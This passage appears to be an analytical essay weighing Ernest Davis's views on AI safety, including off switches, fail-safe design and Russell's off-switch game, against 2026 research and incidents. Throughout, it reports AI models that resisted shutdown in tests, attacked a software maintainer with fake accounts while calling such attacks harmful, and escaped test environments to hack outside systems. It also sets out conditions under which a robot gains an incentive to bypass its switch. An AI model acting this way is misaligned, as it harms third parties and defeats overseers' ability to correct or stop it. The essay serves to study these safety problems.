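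The control suggests that the model was responding to the bad intent implied by the examples, which it could hardly do without some moral understanding. Its conduct changed even though it kept that understanding. Wang and colleagues (2025) then showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore good behaviour. At least by this measure, Davis was right that designers can give a machine moral motivation without great technical difficulty. But the motivation was also easy to remove, even with training that appeared unrelated to ethics.

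An incident in July 2026 bears on Davis's claim more directly, because it involved actions rather than answers to questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and with its cyber safeguards turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

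*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Yet when they asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that it would be harmful.

This is very close to the gap Bensinger described. Davis's rule would not have closed it merely by giving the model more information, since a model that can tell that an attack is harmful can presumably tell that Lincoln would have objected. An explanation more favourable to Davis is that the model did not consider the question while it was working on the task. If so, better training might correct the fault, and newer Claude models did attack less. However, they also stated more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may come from recognizing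 the test. The result is also awkward for Barnett, who had said that models do what people want. This one, once it was a capable agent, did something its developer called "a severe form of dishonesty".

Developers now combine written rules with trained judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that it still sets firm boundaries and requires human oversight, but has dropped much of its detailed guidance on style because more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

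The Model Spec's firm boundaries resemble Davis's minimum standard, and human oversight rules out a machine that decides ethical questions for itself. But the document describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. The company is still researching how to train them to understand why the principles matter, a step in which Davis saw no technical difficulty.

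## Off switches, fail-safe design and the limits of intelligence

Davis wanted other safeguards in case moral rules fail. He told AI Impacts that in any engineering project "one designs for failure", and that AI needs this too. This is fail-safe design, in which the builder assumes that parts of a device will fail and builds it so that a failure does little harm.

In his review of Bostrom, Davis advised that programs with great physical power, such as those that control the power grid or nuclear weapons, should be conventional software whose behaviour people understand very well. They need protection from sabotage by AI, but they already need protection from human saboteurs, and he thought the two problems "not very different". He also said that nobody should write a program that "thinks it has a blank check" to spend the world's resources on any purpose. He wanted every machine to have an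 off switch, and a machine that might have any tendency toward self-preservation to have one that it cannot block. Davis thought this easy to arrange, because the people who build a robot can put a device inside it, out of its reach, that cuts the power or even triggers a small grenade when it receives a signal.

Most of these measures work regardless of the machine's goals. Cutting the power, for example, stops even a badly trained robot. The rule about the blank check is weaker if the limit exists only in what the program has learned, since training might fail to instil it, so a spending cap at the bank would be safer.

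Davis allowed two exceptions to his confidence in off switches. A machine may do a job that is too important to interrupt. If it controls the power grid and the grid fails without it, he said, "you're in trouble". Malicious people may also build machines that nobody can turn off, and he added that such a machine could be very dangerous even with very limited intelligence.

### Margins and backups

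*Rebooting AI* treats the engineering at more length. In an extract printed in The Economist's *Don’t trust AI until we build systems that earn trust*, Marcus and Davis argued that trustworthy AI had to start with good engineering practice, enforced by laws and industry standards, and that the field largely lacked both. Engineers who expect a lift to carry at most half a ton make sure it can carry five, and Marcus and Davis wanted the makers of driverless cars to think the same way. If a pedestrian detector that was right 99.9999% of the time seemed good enough, they should aim for 99.99999%, which would mean a tenth as many errors. Marcus and Davis conceded that nobody could yet design machine-learning systems to such a standard, or even guarantee that they would stay within a given tolerance.

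Good engineers also provide backups, because they cannot foresee everything that could go wrong. A bicycle has two brakes, and the space shuttle had five identical computers, any one of which could keep it flying. For safety-critical work, Marcus and Davis preferred older, well-tested techniques, and they opposed trying out "some hotshot graduate student's latest algorithm" on the power grid. They also wanted any system whose failure would be serious to have a last-ditch way to prevent disaster.

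Speaking for himself, Davis told Long that researchers should not work on robots that build other robots at all. The book is less strict and would allow such work with extreme care and close supervision. It also warns of "unknown danger" from robots that can alter and improve themselves.

Backups help only if they fail independently. Suppose each of two sensors misses one pedestrian in a thousand. If the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million, but if snow blinds both at once, the second adds almost nothing. NASA gave the shuttle's fifth computer separately written software because a bug in the program shared by the other four could have disabled them all together. A company that uses one copy of a language model to check another takes a similar risk, because both copies may have the same fault.

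A bigger weakness of the comparison with lifts is that margins and backups protect against accidents, whose frequency engineers can estimate, whereas a capable AI agent keeps trying different approaches until something works. It may therefore find a gap that chance would hardly ever have exposed. Containing it is more like keeping out burglars than building a bridge. Davis partly recognized this when he compared sabotage by AI with sabotage by people.

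### When a switch helps

The main objection to relying on an off switch is that even a working one helps only if people see in time that they need it and can manage without the machine. Davis addressed the second condition in his exception for the power grid, and his advice to run the grid on conventional software would avoid the problem there. But people can also come to depend on a machine gradually, as when a hospital or a company hands over one task after another until its staff can no longer do the work themselves.

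Recognizing in time that a system needs to be switched off may be harder. *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence* objects that manual switches do not work against a master manipulator, since the people in charge may never want to press them. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, so designers have to plan for the self-preserving tendency that Davis mentioned as a possibility.

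### Russell's machine that is unsure

Russell's proposal addresses the machine's reasons for resisting shutdown. A machine with almost any goal has some reason to avoid being switched off because, as he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. He would therefore build machines that aim to do what is good for people but are unsure what that is. When a person reaches for the switch, such a machine would treat this as evidence that it was about to make a mistake. Davis called the approach "too clever by half" and did not think it addressed the problems that would actually arise.

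*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) models the idea mathematically. A robot is considering an action without knowing its value to a human, U. The robot's only aim is to benefit the human. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

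Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If the robot simply acts, it can expect

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If it defers to a human who judges correctly, the human will stop the action whenever it is bad, so the robot can expect

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Leaving the switch alone gains it 3, which is exactly the loss that the human prevents. In general, the robot's incentive to defer is

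Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the human is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

A robot that is certain of an action's value gains nothing by deferring to the human. If it knows the action is worth +10, it gets 10 whether it acts directly or defers to a human who judges correctly, and any doubt about the human's judgement gives it a reason to bypass the switch. The table shows how this example changes as the robot's confidence grows.

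| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a human who is never wrong | Deferring to a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, a robot that rates the action as probably good does better by deferring only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. When the robot is 70% confident, the human's error rate must be below 30% for deferring to be better, and at 99% confidence it must be below 1%.

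Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child a big red off switch. The worry is that a machine much cleverer than people might come to regard all of them as toddlers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) summarises the 2016 result as a need for balance, since a robot has less incentive to allow a shutdown if it is too certain what a human wants and knows the human to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain, when the human is only partly rational. This is a reason to avoid building AI on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

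Davis's hidden device takes away the machine's ability to prevent a shutdown, and Russell wants to take away its motive as well. This would be a gain, because designers cannot foresee every way a clever machine might make a switch useless, and a machine with no motive to do so will not look for one. But the game assumes much of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve. In it, the robot already cares only about the human's good and has a sensible idea of how unsure it should be, and the human usually judges well. If training produces a robot that cares about something else, the proof does not apply to it, and a switch it cannot reach may be the only protection left. Davis's phrase is unfair to the mathematics, but he had reason to put the switch first, and designers can use both methods.

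### Whether intelligence brings power

Davis was relaxed about off switches partly because he doubted a superintelligence could do much to defeat them. Bostrom had compared the relation of a superintelligence to a human with that of a human to a mouse. Davis asked, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant's brain is far larger, but elephants do not rule over mice. Bostrom also pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size had brought humans an enormous gain in power. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had brought no comparable gain.

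Davis told AI Impacts that if a genius from 2019 turned up in a Neolithic village, the villagers could kill him no matter how much he knew. Davis was also unconvinced by Bostrom's argument that people could get a superintelligence by making a human-level machine faster and bigger. "All that running faster does is to save you time," he wrote in the review. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can do all the same things in ten times the time.

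In MIRI's reply, Bensinger wrote that saving time is the kind of ability that worries Bostrom. He imagined a small community of AI scientists that think a million times faster than people, a speed-up Bostrom considers physically possible. They would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, 2,700 years in a day and 250,000 years in three months. Davis's remark about speed is true, but it does not help the slower side in a contest, which cannot wait. The forum commentary made the same point with a company whose employees take a potion that lets them work ten times faster.

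Bensinger himself noted that if a discovery requires a huge particle accelerator, the AI has to wait for somebody to build it, and people would find it easier to monitor the AI in the meantime. Even if only a tenth of a ten-year project consists of experiments that nobody can hurry, an AI that thinks a million times faster would still need a year to finish it. That is much slower than Bensinger's figures suggest, though still fast enough to be alarming if the project is a weapon. The limit is much weaker in programming, where a machine can test its own work immediately.

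The village example depends on what the genius brings along. Bensinger had imagined a person going back a thousand years with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted, who he thought could conceivably become dominant. Davis's genius seems to bring only what is in his head. AI agents now have more than that, because the people who use them give them computers and often internet access. The villagers also have to realize that the genius is dangerous before they would think to kill him.

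Bensinger also complained that Davis had attributed stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom had made. Bostrom never said that it would be easy to build a generally intelligent machine, or that intelligence could be infinite or bring omnipotence. He described his equations for the growth of intelligence as "intended for illustration only". The forum poster was kinder to Davis, writing that he "doesn't significantly misrepresent" Bostrom, apart from perhaps overstating the probabilities slightly. The poster agreed that Bostrom should have paid more attention to the many dimensions of intelligence, but thought Bostrom clearly did not believe it was a single quantity.

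Davis was fairer about the equations than Bensinger suggests. He wrote that Bostrom would surely call treating intelligence as a single dimension a simplification, but he objected that the prediction of a rapid rise depended on it. Bensinger had a good answer to this too, an argument from the philosopher David Chalmers that needs no overall measure of intelligence. If people can build systems that program better than they do, those systems can build systems that program even better, and other abilities may improve along with programming.

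Bensinger had the better case on omnipotence. An AI does not have to be almost omnipotent to be dangerous. Bensinger noted that humans have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, though human power is limited in important ways. Davis could point to some extravagant passages, such as Bostrom's prediction that a superintelligence would virtually eliminate the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes. He was surely right that superintelligent machines would be limited, but he gave little reason to think the limits would be tight enough to keep people in charge.

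### Safeguards in 2026

So far, limits on what AI can do seem to have protected people more than engineering has. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be good at doing harm covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training.

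They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions.

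This gives some support to Davis's view that AI systems are limited devices, but very little to his view that they are easy to make safe. Nobody knows how well the safeguards would work against a model capable of serious harm, and AI's current limits may not last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. AI that does AI research comes close to the self-improving machines that worried Marcus and Davis.

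AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic have also got out of their test environments and hacked other organizations, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Davis would probably blame bad engineering, and Anthropic's own account largely fits this. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other people's systems. All four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards of the released versions.

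One wrong setting was apparently enough, and backups exist to cover that kind of weakness. Anthropic also missed one incident, from January 2026, in its first search of about 141,000 transcripts and did not find it until August. For those seven months an off switch would not have helped, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to stop. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

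OpenAI's case is harder to explain as a simple mistake. Its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reported that, weeks earlier, the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's statement *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an unauthorized message board that came back after a wipe, and difficult tasks that gave the models no safe way to stop.

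OpenAI at first saw the break-in mainly as a security issue. It later attributed the break-in to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company still regarded the problem as "mostly prosaic", and disagreed.

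Stronger barriers and a prompt response to the warnings would probably have prevented much of this, and the models might never have reached Hugging Face. But when Davis spoke of AI doing the wrong thing, he had in mind "sheer inadvertence and incompetent design", and these models were actively working against their containment. They do not seem to have been malevolent or to have had purposes of their own, so the incident falls short of the evidence he said would change his mind. It is more like Russell's robot, which does something terrible while trying to fetch the milk. Fail-safe design can allow for such behaviour, but only if designers treat their own model as a possible intruder, which goes well beyond what Marcus and Davis asked for when they gave lifts and bicycle brakes as examples.

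Marcus and Davis also wanted the law to enforce good engineering, and the European Commission may soon test how far it can. According to Stanciuc, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests, so some legal experts doubt that it applies. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.
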